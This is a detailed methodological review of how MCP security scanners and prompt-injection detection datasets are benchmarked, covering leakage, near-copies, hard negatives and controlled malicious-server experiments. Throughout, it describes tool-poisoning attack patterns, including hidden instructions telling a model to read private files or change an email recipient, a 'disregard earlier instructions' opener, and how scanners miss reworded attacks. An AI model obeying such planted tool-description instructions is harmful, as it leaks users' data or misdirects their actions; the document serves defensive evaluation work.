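These limits are optimistic. Workloft's 42 tools come from four servers, and tools on one server tend to share an author and a style, so they carry less information than 42 unrelated tools. The formula also assumes that the makers did not adjust the rules to remove alerts on these items. PkgRadar calls its test set held-out, meaning unused during development, but the company also says it releases no rule change that causes a false positive on that set. A maker who enforces this policy will report perfect precision on the set in every release, even if its scanner raises false alarms on other packages.

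PkgRadar's precision also benefits from its test set, which has 5,033 malicious packages and only 157 harmless ones, plus another 6,329 that nobody could unpack. Without running the packages, PkgRadar has a recall of 62.5%. If one package in 1,000 were malicious and the false positive rate were 1.9%, the highest rate consistent with the test results, only about 3% of alerts would be correct.

### What makers' own fixtures are good for

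Scanner makers have good reasons to test on their own fixtures. A developer who changes a rule needs to know within minutes whether the scanner still catches what it caught before, and that requires test cases with known answers. An independent collection of real servers is unsuitable for this, since half of its labels may be in dispute. Each new mcpvuln rule must come with a case it should flag, a case it should ignore, and a fresh benchmark run. The project's automated checks reject any release with more than 0.05 findings per 100 lines of clean code. The frozen set of 22 flaws also allows a fair comparison between versions of the same scanner, though it poorly estimates recall on other people's code.

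Workloft's test fits its purpose better than the calculation above may suggest. The company wants to watch its own servers, and the 42 tools are the ones its scan can reach, so it has observed no false alerts on nearly all the tools it wants to watch. The calculation matters for anyone who wants to use the scan on other servers. Alfred and Bob also list the gaps, including that five remote servers refuse an unattended scan and that a plainly worded attack would probably slip through.

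Several makers publish results that count against them. windshock printed the four wrongly blocked configurations next to the five successes. mcpvuln's page includes the statement "Recall on unseen code is unmeasured". trustmcp's maker reports that the scanner detected six of the ten DVMCP training challenges, partly detected one and missed three. DVMCP also has Docker versions of most challenges, and the maker reports that trustmcp detected only four of those, two of them through alerts that did not match the intended flaw. Other makers report errors on public servers. SpiderRating's *We scanned 15,000 MCP servers. Here's where our scanner breaks down* gives its scanner's error rates on security-themed servers, and getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* reports that most of its scanner's 862 findings were false. Makers have little reason to invent errors, so these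 figures deserve more trust than the perfect scores, although makers can still choose which errors to look for.

### Conditions for a fair head-to-head

A ranking is much harder to trust when its author also chooses how to run the competing scanners. Firmis calls its *We Benchmarked 10 Agent Security Scanners Across 42 Repos* (2026) the first independent benchmark of its kind, although Firmis makes the scanner that came first. A language model judged 4,168 findings, of which 3,898 came from Firmis' own rule-based layer. After a second layer with a language model had filtered these, the product reported 139 findings, and the judge accepted 93. Firmis reports this as 66.9% precision and says it excluded ambiguous findings, but the 139 include 28 ambiguous ones. Excluding them gives 84%, so the error understates Firmis' precision. The benchmark doesn't measure recall, because the judge saw only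 findings that some scanner had reported.

Snyk Agent Scan, Cisco MCP Scanner and Tencent's scanner all reported nothing on the 42 repositories, seven of which belonged to the MCP category. Firmis attributes the zeros to scope and mentions tools for container images and dependency checks, but Snyk's and Cisco's products do inspect MCP servers. More likely, they received nothing they could inspect. Snyk's scanner and three of Cisco's four engines work on tool definitions, so running them on a folder of source code may produce an empty report that looks the same as a clean one.

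Evaluators can avoid this by saving each scanner's input and confirming that it contains the planted text. They also need the right credentials. Snyk's scanner needs an account token and, according to its README, automated runs also need an option that starts every local server without asking for consent. Cisco's judge needs a key from a model provider, and its AI Defense engine needs one from Cisco. A run of Cisco's scanner without keys tests only the YARA rules, and the results table should name that engine instead of the whole product, as windshock's does.

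A scanner's version can affect results more than the choice of scanner. mcpvuln 0.1.0 raised 158 times as many findings on clean code as version 0.2.0 did. windshock's results omit the versions of Cisco's and Snyk's scanners, so nobody can reproduce those two results exactly. For products that rely on a cloud service, the record should also include the run date.

Scanners that use a language model need several test runs because a single run can mislead. Block tested three prompts for a code scanner built on Claude Opus 4.6, three times each. The prompt with the best overall score found a critical flaw in the handling of login tokens in some runs and missed it in others. Block's program also reads the answer key from outside the folder being scanned, since a language model may read a key stored inside it. Folder names such as `vuln-exec` and `normal-strict` in windshock's lab could reveal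 the answers too, so anyone testing such a scanner on the lab should rename them first.

Matching the scope is the hardest condition to meet. One workable approach is to label each expected finding with its type and the location of the evidence, score each scanner only on the types it claims to detect, and publish the full table beside that score. The score avoids penalizing specialized scanners for findings outside their scope, while the full table shows when a vendor has narrowed its claims to get a perfect record. Scanners also differ in how much risk justifies an alert. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) contrasts a study in which existing scanners marked 96.89% of public servers as risky with Schipper's own scanner, which puts 63% in its lowest risk band.

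### Independent runs and commercial scanners

No independent public test reports both the recall and the false positive rate of a commercial MCP scanner. The closest academic result covers one free engine of Cisco MCP Scanner, which also has a commercial engine. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested version 4.8.1 offline on recorded sessions in which an AI agent worked with normal or tampered MCP servers. The test used all ten bundled sets of YARA rules, without the language-model judge or the cloud service. The engine flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the 1,140 others, which is no better than chance.

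Recall was low for two reasons. Of the 82 tampered servers, 52 behaved differently from the originals but had identical tool definitions, so a scanner that reads only definitions could have caught at most 30. The other 30 carried instructions that paraphrase known attacks, while the rules match particular published phrases. This is the clearest evidence so far that a rule set can do well on published payloads and fail on new wording.

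The false positive rate may be overstated, because the sessions counted as harmless appear to include some in which a planted attack failed. A warning about a poisoned description in such a session would be correct before installation, but it counts here as an error. The researchers also compared Cisco's engine with their own detectors, which they trained on the same collection. These detectors read a record of what the agent and server did, which a scanner that runs before installation never has. One of them caught 92.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 3.8%.

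For its April 2026 audit, AppSec Santa ran Snyk's mcp-scan 0.4.3 and Cisco's scanner 4.3.0 on 33 public servers with 433 tools. Nobody knows how many of those servers contain attacks, so the audit can't measure recall. Patel promises a tested comparison in *MCP security scanners compared*, but covers four general types of scanner instead of actual products and calls the figures illustrative.

Independent reviewers may eventually fill this gap. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* directory listed 17 products, five of them commercial or cloud services, and marked all their lab tests as pending. Vendors' own publications mostly report what their scanners find. Enkrypt AI, for example, says that 32% of more than 1,000 servers had a critical vulnerability. Like Tencent's total, this figure is not evidence of accuracy. Other vendors test a free product but sell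 a different one. trustmcp has published results only for its free version, while its paid tier also uses a language model to read descriptions and checks for harmful combinations of servers.

A company considering a commercial scanner can run its own trial. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of harmless tools get a false alert, it needs to scan about 300 harmless tools from many different servers with no false alerts. It also needs poisoned tool descriptions in wording the vendor has never seen. Scanning each original description as well as its poisoned copy helps check that the added instruction set off the alert, and not the tool's ordinary powers.

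## Labelled collections of malicious and benign tool descriptions

Several research groups have published large collections of text that agents read, with each item labelled malicious or benign. With hundreds or thousands of items, evaluators can measure error rates far more precisely than with ten training challenges or 24 expected findings. But few people would write thousands of attacks by hand, so researchers generate most of them from a few patterns. A detector can then score well by learning those patterns.

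### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built its test cases from 45 real MCP servers with 353 working tools, and later studies have reused its poisoned descriptions. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. To produce the cases, the team gave GPT-4 or Gemini 2.5 examples of an attack pattern and the full list of a server's real tools, and asked it to invent a new tool with a hidden instruction that one of the real tools could carry out. People reviewed every case to confirm that a real tool could perform the action and that the model hadn't made up parameters.

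| Pattern | Cases | What the poisoned description does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit trigger, function hijacking | 224 | Imitates a common tool, such as a clock. When the user asks for the time, it directs the model to use a more powerful tool to read a private file |
| Implicit trigger, function hijacking | 548 | Poses as a background check and sets a rule that the model must do something harmful before a whole class of ordinary actions |
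| Implicit trigger, parameter tampering | 725 | Sets a rule that changes one input of another tool, such as the recipient of an email |

In MCPTox, the model never has to run the poisoned tool, because a legitimate tool does the harm. All the evidence is therefore in the description and available to a scanner that reads only definitions. The three attack patterns add up to 1,497 cases, but the paper's headline figure is 1,348, and the paper gives the number of risk categories as both 10 and 11, so anyone who scores a scanner on MCPTox should count the items in their downloaded file.

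According to the MCPTox team, an effective poisoned description has a condition that triggers the action, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. The team checked this with attacks from InjecAgent, an older collection designed for text that tools return. Most of these attacks are bare commands with no trigger. When placed in tool descriptions, they misled the model Qwen3-8b, with its reasoning mode on, in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks.

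The team also made two more conspicuous versions of the cases, one opening with a tag that marks the text as important and the other with a stock phrase telling the model to disregard earlier instructions. These openers raised the average success rate by only 2.0% and 2.6%, so an attacker can leave out the words that simple rules look for with little effect on success. An evaluator could measure how much a scanner depends on those words by comparing its recall on the plain and conspicuous versions of the same cases.

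Wang, Gao and colleagues built MCPTox to test models rather than scanners. They put each poisoned tool in a model's prompt beside the server's real tools, sent the user's request and recorded which tools the model called. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and every model refused fewer than 3% of them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. MCPTox has no labelled harmless set, although the 353 real tools could serve as controls once somebody has checked them.

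### An instruction in the text, or a model that obeyed it

Evaluating a scanner requires tool descriptions labelled by whether they contain an injected instruction. MCPTox's scores instead measure whether the instruction made a model misbehave, which depends on the description, the model, the user's request and the other available tools.

A scanner's score can depend heavily on which descriptions are labelled malicious. Suppose a scanner flags every description in a set of 1,000 poisoned ones. If every description with injected instructions is labelled malicious, its precision is 100%. If only the descriptions that misled a model are labelled malicious, the precision of the same flags depends on the model. OpenAI's o1-mini obeyed 72.8% of the MCPTox attacks, which would put precision at about 73%. Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off obeyed 5.1%, which would put it at about 5%.

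Labels based on behaviour also require a definition of misbehaviour. MCPTox counts an attack as failed if the description misleads the model but the model calls the poisoned tool itself instead of a legitimate one. These cases made up 18.9% of the failures.

Labels based on content have a similar problem, since not every instruction to the model is an attack. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) first checks whether a description contains instruction-like text, then whether that text changes which tools the model calls. It identifies six suspicious descriptions on the public registry mcp.so, four of them demonstrations of the attack. One of the six contains an instruction for the model to call a tool named `mark_email_as_handled` after finishing its current task. This could be a legitimate part of an email workflow, so an answer key that labels injected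 instructions needs a written rule about purpose. A workable rule would be based on whether the instruction serves the tool's stated purpose.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* measures how much the definition of a malicious session affects detectors' measured performance. The paper labels an agent's session malicious only if the attack took effect, then re-evaluates seven trained detectors under two broader definitions. It uses AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random malicious session a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding sessions in which the agent used the poisoned item without the expected effect changed AUROC by between −0.045 and +0.010. Adding sessions in which the poisoned item was present but the agent never used it lowered AUROC by between 0.081 and 0.179.

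Those unused items left little trace for a detector that monitors behaviour. A scanner that runs before installation should still flag them, since the next user's request may trigger them. Its ground truth should be labels based on content, and success rates against models are better used to rank the severity of the attacks it misses.

### A perfect score on 142 descriptions

Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, built a detection test using 485 malicious tool descriptions in 11 classes from MCPTox. For benign examples, they wrote a program to collect tool descriptions from GitHub repositories, mostly popular servers from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian. They read these descriptions to check that they were in English and contained no attack. The combined set has 1,440 descriptions.

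The researchers set aside about 10% of the descriptions (94 benign and 48 malicious) for the final test. They enlarged the rest from roughly 1,000 to nearly 4,000 by translating each description into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and back into English, discarding any result too close to its original. Because they set the test items aside first, no paraphrase of a test item entered the training data.

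They trained three classifiers. The support vector classifier (SVC) weighs the words in a description regardless of their order. The BiLSTM is a neural network that processes the text in both directions, and BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on general English. For comparison, they also ran BERT without further training and the unmodified YARA rules from Cisco's MCP Scanner. They do not give the scanner's version.

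| Detector | Malicious flagged (of 48) | Benign flagged (of 94) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVC, BiLSTM and trained BERT (each) | 48 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Cisco's YARA rules | 10 | 6 | 20.8% | 62.5% |
| BERT without further training | 2 | 16 | 4.2% | 11.1% |

Identifying the type of attack was harder. SVC classified 91.5% of the test items correctly, BERT 88.7% and BiLSTM 76.1%. Even so, only SVC confused an attack with a benign description, and only once.

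Mattsson and colleagues took every malicious description from MCPTox and every benign one from a public repository. A classifier that had learned only to recognise MCPTox's style would also have scored 100%, so their data can't support their conclusion that the trained models make rules such as Cisco's "largely obsolete".

Several of the study's results fit this explanation. Three very different classifiers all scored perfectly, including one that ignores word order, which suggests that the vocabulary alone separates the classes. The words "must", "should" and "will" pushed BERT towards a malicious verdict, and "get", "list" and "details" towards a benign one, while "delete" and "execute" had little influence. MCPTox's patterns mostly set rules for the model to follow, so their descriptions often contain "must". An honest description saying that the model must log in before searching has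 the same cue, while an attack phrased as a neutral fact about how the tool works may not.

This doesn't prove that the classifiers ignored the attacks, since these attacks rely partly on imperative wording. The test can't separate the two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the only attacks their models were trained on came from MCPTox, and that the models may perform poorly on descriptions that differ much from it. Catching 48 out of 48 attacks implies a recall above about 94%, at 95% confidence, but only for further descriptions from MCPTox.

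*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested whether classifiers for general prompt attacks work on datasets they weren't trained on. It combined 18 datasets, with 105,000 prompts in total, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. With random splits, the AUROC was 0.996. When the paper held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but hardly changed on another. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

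Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for this test. Of the resulting 17, eleven were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their samples correctly just by recognising the dataset. The classifier study's data is more extreme, with only two kinds of source and one label for each. The drop Fomin found may not be the same size for tool descriptions, but it shows that a classifier can score almost perfectly on a random split and considerably worse on new sources.

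### Leakage and near-copies

Leakage occurs when a scanner's developers had access to test items, or close copies of them, while making its rules or model. It can come from published attacks, or from a random split that puts one version of an attack in the training data and a near-copy in the test set. A related problem, source recognition, can occur without leakage, because a classifier can recognise a source's style without having seen any test item.

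Near-copies can inflate recall when they are split between training and test data. Suppose a collection has 500 attacks, each in an original and a lightly reworded version, making 1,000 malicious descriptions. A classifier catches every description whose other version was in its training data, but only 40% of attacks that are new to it. If the evaluator picks 200 descriptions at random for the test and trains on the other 800, about 160 of the 200 will have their other version in the training data. The classifier catches all 160 of these and 16 of the remaining 40, so recall is about 176 out of 200, or 88%. If the evaluator instead keeps both versions of each attack on the same side of the split, recall is 40%, which is what a user facing new attacks would get.

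More copies make the inflation worse. Suppose each attack has *k* versions, a share *t* of the items is used for testing, and the classifier's recall on new attacks is *u*. The expected recall on a large random split is then about 1 − *t*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *u*). With *t* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.4, expected recall is 97.6% with three versions of each attack and 99.9% with five. A real classifier won't catch every near-copy, so the inflation will usually be smaller. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, since the reworded versions remain.

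### MCP-AttackBench, MCPSecBench and MCPXKIT

A large collection can have little variety. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCP-AttackBench, a set of 70,448 attacks for training and testing a layered detector, which is a different program from windshock's mcp-guard. About 97% of the attacks (68,172) combine one of 38 jailbreak templates with one of 1,837 instructions that GPT-4 wrote. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules. Since 38 × 1,837 is 69,806, the set contains almost every possible combination. Each template appears about 1,800 times, so a random split of the full collection would put every template in both the training and test sets.

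The other 2,276 items are closer to what a scanner would face. They consist of 647 command and database injection strings adapted from public lists, 473 attacks that GPT-4 wrote, and 1,156 that the researchers constructed, many from the metadata of real tools. None of the listed sources is a malicious server found in the wild.

Xing and colleagues ran their experiments on a subset of 2,153 attacks and 3,105 benign tool descriptions. Before splitting the data, they removed items that were nearly identical in meaning, which limits close copies but leaves shared templates in place. They trained on 80% and tested on 20%, dividing each sub-type of attack in those proportions, so every type was in both parts. Their percentages imply that the trained detector caught 404 of 432 test attacks and raised 14 false alerts on 621 benign descriptions. The open-source mcp-scan, with GPT-4o-mini as its judge,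 caught 370 and raised one false alert. The trained detector had an advantage because only it had trained on the same collection. The mcp-scan result doesn't apply to Snyk's current analysis service.

The same team wrote both the rule, which searches for a tag marking text as important, and the 40 test items, which contain that tag. The rule scored 100% on its subset. As with scanner makers' own fixtures, this shows that the rule works as intended.

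MCPSecBench and MCPXKIT are sets of working attacks, not collections of labelled text. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) implements 17 types of attack on clients, servers, hosts and the connection between them. It reports 15 runs of each type on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and version 2.3.29 of the code editor Cursor. Prompt injection never succeeded on Claude Desktop and always succeeded on Cursor. The paper tests protections that work while the agent is running and leaves out scanners such as mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard.

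In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) catalogued 31 types of attack, some new and some from earlier reports, and rated how well the ones they tested worked. Mattsson and colleagues cite the toolkit as MCPLib. At most 15 of the 31 types put their payload in a tool's description, so a scanner that reads only tool definitions couldn't be expected to find the rest.

| Collection | Size | Source of the items | What the score measures |
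|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | 1,348 cases (headline figure) | Language models wrote all the attacks from three patterns, and people checked them | How often models obey |
| Mattsson and colleagues' set | 1,440 descriptions | About a third from MCPTox, the rest from public repositories | Detection |
| MCP-AttackBench | 70,448 attacks | About 99% generated or constructed, 1% adapted from public lists | Detection |
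| MCPSecBench | 17 attack types | Researchers implemented them all, one using a real client with a known flaw | Attack success and refusal |
| MCPXKIT | 31 attack types | Researchers implemented most of them | How well attacks work |

### Checks on MCP data

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) contains the most thorough check for these problems on MCP data. In it, the two researchers audit their own test of CASCADE, their program for screening text before it reaches an MCP host. The test set has 5,000 records, 3,479 of them malicious, and includes general prompts as well as tool descriptions.

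About two thirds of the records (65.6%) are another text wrapped in one of five fixed frames that imitate part of a tool-using conversation. Four of the frames surround only malicious texts, and the fifth surrounds only benign ones. A rule the researchers wrote to match only the four malicious frames caught 72.8% of all malicious records with no false positives. Their own engine of 93 patterns caught 61.1%, with a false positive rate of 6.05%.

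The frames also improved the results of CASCADE's full pipeline. The pipeline flagged 86% of malicious texts without a frame and 98% of the same texts in a frame. Framing lowered the share of benign texts it flagged from 21% to 3%. On the whole collection, recall was 94.8% and the false positive rate was 11.7%. On distinct texts without frames, recall was 85.8% and the false positive rate was 21.1%. The unframed figures better indicate how CASCADE would treat new text, but they are still optimistic because its developers used the same collection to build it.

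CASCADE compares each input with 561 stored examples, 73% of which appear word for word in the test set. Among unframed malicious texts, recall was 92.4% on the shared ones and 83.2% on the others. Removing all the shared records barely changed overall recall, because most of them were unframed texts, the hardest kind to detect, and removing them also made the test easier. An evaluator who removes leaked items should therefore compare results within groups of similar difficulty.

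CASCADE can also refer an input to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. The headline figures count referrals as detections, and the pipeline referred 68.5% of all inputs. If only blocked inputs count, recall falls to 0.8%. Evaluations of scanners with a middle verdict such as "suspicious" also need to disclose how often the scanner gives that verdict and whether it counts as a detection.

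### How to split and reword a test set

Putting every version of an attack on the same side of the split keeps near-copies from appearing in both the training and test data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) does this for 10,000 general prompt injections, each written once as a delayed, conditional instruction and once as an immediate command. Its split has 31,998 training rows and 8,002 test rows.

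A stricter split holds out a whole template or family of attacks. With MCPTox, an evaluator could train on two of the three patterns, test on the third, and repeat for each pattern. All cases from one server should also stay on the same side of the split, since their descriptions refer to the same tools. The kernel-level study held out each of its seven attack families in turn and reported that its detectors generalised to unseen families. Those detectors read records of whole sessions, so the result is weak evidence about scanners that read descriptions. Neither Mattsson and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues held out families.

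Splitting attacks by date deals with leakage through publication. MCPTox has been public since August 2025, so anyone who updated a rule set or trained a language model after that may have used it. The evaluator records when each attack first appeared, compares this with the release date of the scanner's rules and the training cutoff of any model it uses, and scores earlier and later attacks separately. Lower recall on newer attacks may mean leakage, but the newer attacks may also be harder. A recent date doesn't guarantee that an attack is new, because people often copy old attacks into new collections.

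Paraphrasing tests whether a scanner depends on exact wording. The evaluator rewrites each malicious description, confirms that the hidden instruction survived, and scans both versions. The benign descriptions need paraphrasing too, or the rewriting style will distinguish them from the attacks. Mattsson and colleagues used back-translation only to enlarge their training data, but the method would also work on test items.

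### Hard negatives

All of these methods change the malicious items. A test set can also change its harmless items by including hard negatives, such as an honest description saying that a tool must be called first. These show whether a detector reacts to an attack or only to words that attacks often contain. Phrases like "must be called first" are common enough in honest software to set off alerts on real servers.

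*MalTool* (2026) reports that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and Ant Group's MCPScan wrongly flagged between 30% and over 50% of benign real-world tools in most categories. Two of its researchers read 200 of the tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found none that were explicitly malicious.

To separate wording from intent, a test set needs four kinds of description.

| | Commanding words such as "must" | Plain wording |
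|---|---|---|
| Attack | A fake security check that orders the model to read a private file | A description that mentions, as if it were a technical detail, that requests include the contents of a private file |
| Harmless | A booking tool that tells the model it must check availability first | A tool that lists a user's calendar entries |

A detector that looks only for commanding words will be perfect on a set where every malicious description contains them and no benign description does. It will get half the items wrong on a set that also includes malicious descriptions without commanding words and benign descriptions with them, in equal numbers of all four kinds. The classifier study probably has few items of these last two kinds, because most of its attacks follow MCPTox's commanding patterns and its benign descriptions were not chosen to resemble them.

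The same principle applies to templates, file names, tags and security vocabulary. If a feature appears in the attacks, it should also appear in harmless items, and the collection should include attacks without it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend putting neutral frames around both classes, linking each derived record to its original with an identifier, and publishing the score of a baseline that uses only the frame. For tool descriptions, a rule that flags "must", "should" and "will" would be an equally simple baseline. If it scores close to a trained model, the test set is too easy to be useful for ranking detectors.

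Evaluations should report the false positive rate on hard negatives separately. If hard negatives make up a tenth of the harmless items and the detector flags half of them but no other harmless items, the overall false positive rate is only 5%.

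## Malicious servers built for controlled experiments

A collection of labelled tool descriptions can't test a scanner that reads source code or launch commands, because the descriptions have no code behind them. Some researchers therefore build complete, working malicious servers. They know which attacks each server contains, and they can connect it to a model and record what happens. Two such experiments, published a year apart, tested three of the scanners described earlier. The scanners missed many of the attacks, and two of them missed most, but the design of each experiment limits what can be concluded from these results.

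### The 120-server experiment

Zhao and colleagues wrote one working server by hand for each of their twelve attack categories. They then wrote a generator that assembles new servers from ready-made parts. Its malicious parts are 5 launch commands, 7 pieces of start-up code, 10 tools, 10 resources (data the server offers for reading) and 5 prompts (templates the user can select). It also has 30 harmless tools, 10 harmless resources and 5 harmless prompts, which make the servers look different. Each server is a folder with runnable source code and a configuration file. They generated 120 servers, ten for each category.

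The September 2025 paper tested Invariant Labs' mcp-scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, the latter with GPT-4o as its model, on these servers. It doesn't give a version for either scanner. Since then, Snyk's Agent Scan has replaced mcp-scan, and AI-Infra-Guard has gone from covering nine categories of risk to 14, so the results may not hold for the current products.

Zhao and colleagues counted a detection only if the scanner identified the attack planted in the server. They recorded a miss if AI-Infra-Guard warned only that user input had too much influence over a server and the planted attack was something else. They applied the rule by reading AI-Infra-Guard's reports, which contain a security level, a score and a list of vulnerabilities. For mcp-scan, they accepted any explicit warning that the server or one of its tools was dangerous. The strict rule avoids crediting a scanner for flagging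 a tool's ordinary powers. It also lowers scores, so the results aren't comparable with those of evaluations that count every alert.

Mcp-scan caught 4 of the 120 servers, and all four had poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard did much better, but its results varied widely with the location of the attack.

| Kind of attack | Where it is | AI-Infra-Guard's detections (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Command or code | Launch configuration | 8 |
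| Command or code | Start-up code | 10 |
| Command or code | Tool code | 7 |
| Command or code | Resource code | 10 |
| Command or code | Prompt code | 10 |
| Text | Server name and description | 0 |
| Text | Tool definition | 4 |
| Text | Tool output | 2 |
| Text | Resource description | 0 |
| Text | Resource output | 7 |
| Text | Prompt description | 5 |

The scanner caught 45 of the 50 servers with malicious commands or code, but only 18 of the 60 with misleading text. Zhao and colleagues also list the twelfth category, misleading prompt output, among the scanner's weak areas. In their discussion, they count prompt descriptions among the strong categories and leave out prompt code, which doesn't match their results table. The table is more plausible, because attacks in prompt code consist of injected code, which the scanner usually caught in other categories.

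Some of the misleading text would be hard for a person to judge as well. One of the paper's examples is a server whose name suggests it is PayPal's official one. A scanner can detect this only if it has a record of which server belongs to PayPal. Another example is a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health information and gives allergies as the reason, which an honest developer who collects too much data might also do.

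Mcp-scan caught only 4 of the 120 servers, mostly because it reads tool descriptions and only ten of the servers had their attack in a tool definition. It caught four of those ten, the same number as AI-Infra-Guard. With such a small sample, this result is compatible with a true recall between about 12% and 74%. Mcp-scan starts local servers, so the attack in the ten servers with malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

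### Servers that share parts

Zhao and colleagues calculate that 10 tools and 10 resources can be combined into (2¹⁰ − 1)² = 1,046,529 different servers, since a server can have any non-empty selection of each. An attacker could therefore easily flood a directory with servers that aren't exact copies. But the number of different attacks is no larger than the number of malicious parts. A scanner that recognises a malicious tool in one server will probably recognise it in the others, whatever harmless tools surround it.

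The generator's listed pools contain 37 malicious parts, which supply 110 servers in eleven of the twelve categories. No pool covers the remaining category, misleading server names and descriptions. Each part therefore appears in about three servers on average. The ten servers with malicious start-up code draw on seven pieces of code, so at least one is repeated. Prompts are repeated more, with five malicious prompts supplying 30 servers in three categories. If each prompt belongs to one category, the ten servers with malicious prompt code contain at most three different attacks. Even a perfect score on those servers would then rule out only a recall below 37%, as with DVMCP's three challenges with hidden instructions.

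The same problem affects the totals. AI-Infra-Guard caught 63 of the 110 servers in the table, or 57%. If all 110 were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. If servers that share a part always got the same verdict, the 110 would provide only as much information as about 37 independent cases, and the margin would be about 16 points. The actual margin is probably between the two, because a scanner based on a language model may catch an attack in one server and miss it in another. Neither margin includes the larger uncertainty about whether the 37 parts resemble what real attackers write.

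An evaluator who reuses the generator should report results by malicious part as well as by server, giving the number of servers that contain each part and the number of those that the scanner caught. Readers could then distinguish a part that the scanner always catches from one that it catches in half of the servers containing it.

### No harmless servers

All 120 servers are malicious, so the experiment can't measure a false positive rate. Under the strict rule, a scanner that merely flags every server doesn't get full marks, but one that reports a long list of possible problems for each server could still score well.

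The lack of harmless servers as controls matters most for AI-Infra-Guard's best results. Its eight detections among launch configurations could mean that it distinguishes dangerous commands from ordinary ones, or that it flags many launch commands of either kind, much as windshock's mcp-guard blocked four of five legitimate configurations. The test can't show which explanation is correct.

The team could have added controls with little extra work, since the generator already had 45 harmless parts. For each malicious server, they could have built a control with the same harmless parts and a harmless replacement for the malicious one. A scanner that flagged both servers for the same reason would not have found the attack. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of vulnerable servers, instead used 130 benign real-world servers as controls, matched to its vulnerable ones by programming language and number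 of tools.

### Cost and unstable verdicts

Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. Scanning the 120 servers once, one at a time, would cost about $60 and take 20 hours. Scanning the 16,000 public servers counted in the paper the same way would cost about $8,000 and take 111 days. Parallel scans would finish sooner, and newer models may change the price.

The cost affects how well accuracy can be measured, because one run isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues report that the scanner's results are unstable because it relies on a language model, but they give only one count per category, with no spread across repeated runs. The four detections out of ten for poisoned tool definitions could mean that the scanner always catches four of the servers and never catches the other six, or that it has a 40% chance of catching each server on each run.

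In the first case, scanning again finds nothing new. In the second, a user who scans each server three times and acts on any alert would catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the attacks, provided the runs are independent. The extra scans would also raise the number of false alerts, and measuring that increase requires harmless servers. Scanning each of the 120 servers and a harmless twin five times would distinguish the two cases and measure the false alerts, at a cost of about $600.

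### Tampered copies of real servers

For the second experiment, the test of Cisco's YARA rules on recorded sessions, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* started with 31 real third-party MCP servers. Their source code was changed by hand to imitate an attacker taking over a software package, which produced 82 tampered versions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 running in the Claude Code command-line program, then performed ordinary tasks while connected to an original or a tampered server. Each session ran in a fresh container with fake credentials.

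Before the agent started, the system saved the server's tool list. During the session, it recorded the conversation and the system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact another machine). Most of the study concerns detectors that use these recordings. Cisco MCP Scanner 4.8.1 received only the saved tool lists and ran offline with only its YARA rules. The researchers counted an alert whenever any rule matched.

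The scanner processed 1,907 sessions. The researchers left out 14 to match an earlier comparison and another 22 because their labels were ambiguous, which leaves 1,871. Converted to counts, the recall of 15.9% and the false positive rate of 16.3% give this confusion matrix:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour took effect | 116 | 615 | 731 |
| All other sessions | 186 | 954 | 1,140 |
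| Total | 302 | 1,569 | 1,871 |

The scanner's precision is 38.4%, with 116 of its 302 alerts correct. Picking sessions at random would give slightly better precision, because 731 of the 1,871 sessions (39.1%) are malicious. Among the sessions without an alert, 39.2% are malicious. Under this labelling, an alert therefore gives almost no information about whether a session is malicious.

This doesn't depend on the mix of sessions. By Bayes' rule, an alert multiplies the odds that an item is bad by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, which is 0.159 / 0.163, or about 0.97. A useful alert needs a ratio well above 1. If one server in 100 were malicious, an alert from a scanner with these rates would leave the probability that the flagged server is malicious at about 1%.

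### Alerts on unchanged text

The 1,871 sessions gave the scanner at most 61 different tool lists to check, 31 original and 30 altered, because 52 of the 82 tampered versions leave the tool list unchanged. YARA rules always give the same verdict on the same text, so a tool list that appears in 50 sessions gets 50 identical verdicts. The 15.9% and 16.3% are averages over the verdicts on those few lists, weighted by how often each server appeared in each group of sessions.

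Some of the 116 correct alerts may also be correct by accident. A rule that matches the description of a file-reading tool will still match the unchanged description after somebody alters the tool's code to steal credentials. The evaluation counts the first alert as false and the second as a detection, although the same words triggered both. The second alert would not count under Zhao and colleagues' strict rule, because it doesn't identify the attack. Since the evaluation of Cisco's scanner counted any match, the scanner's rules may have recognised fewer than 15.9% of the planted attacks.

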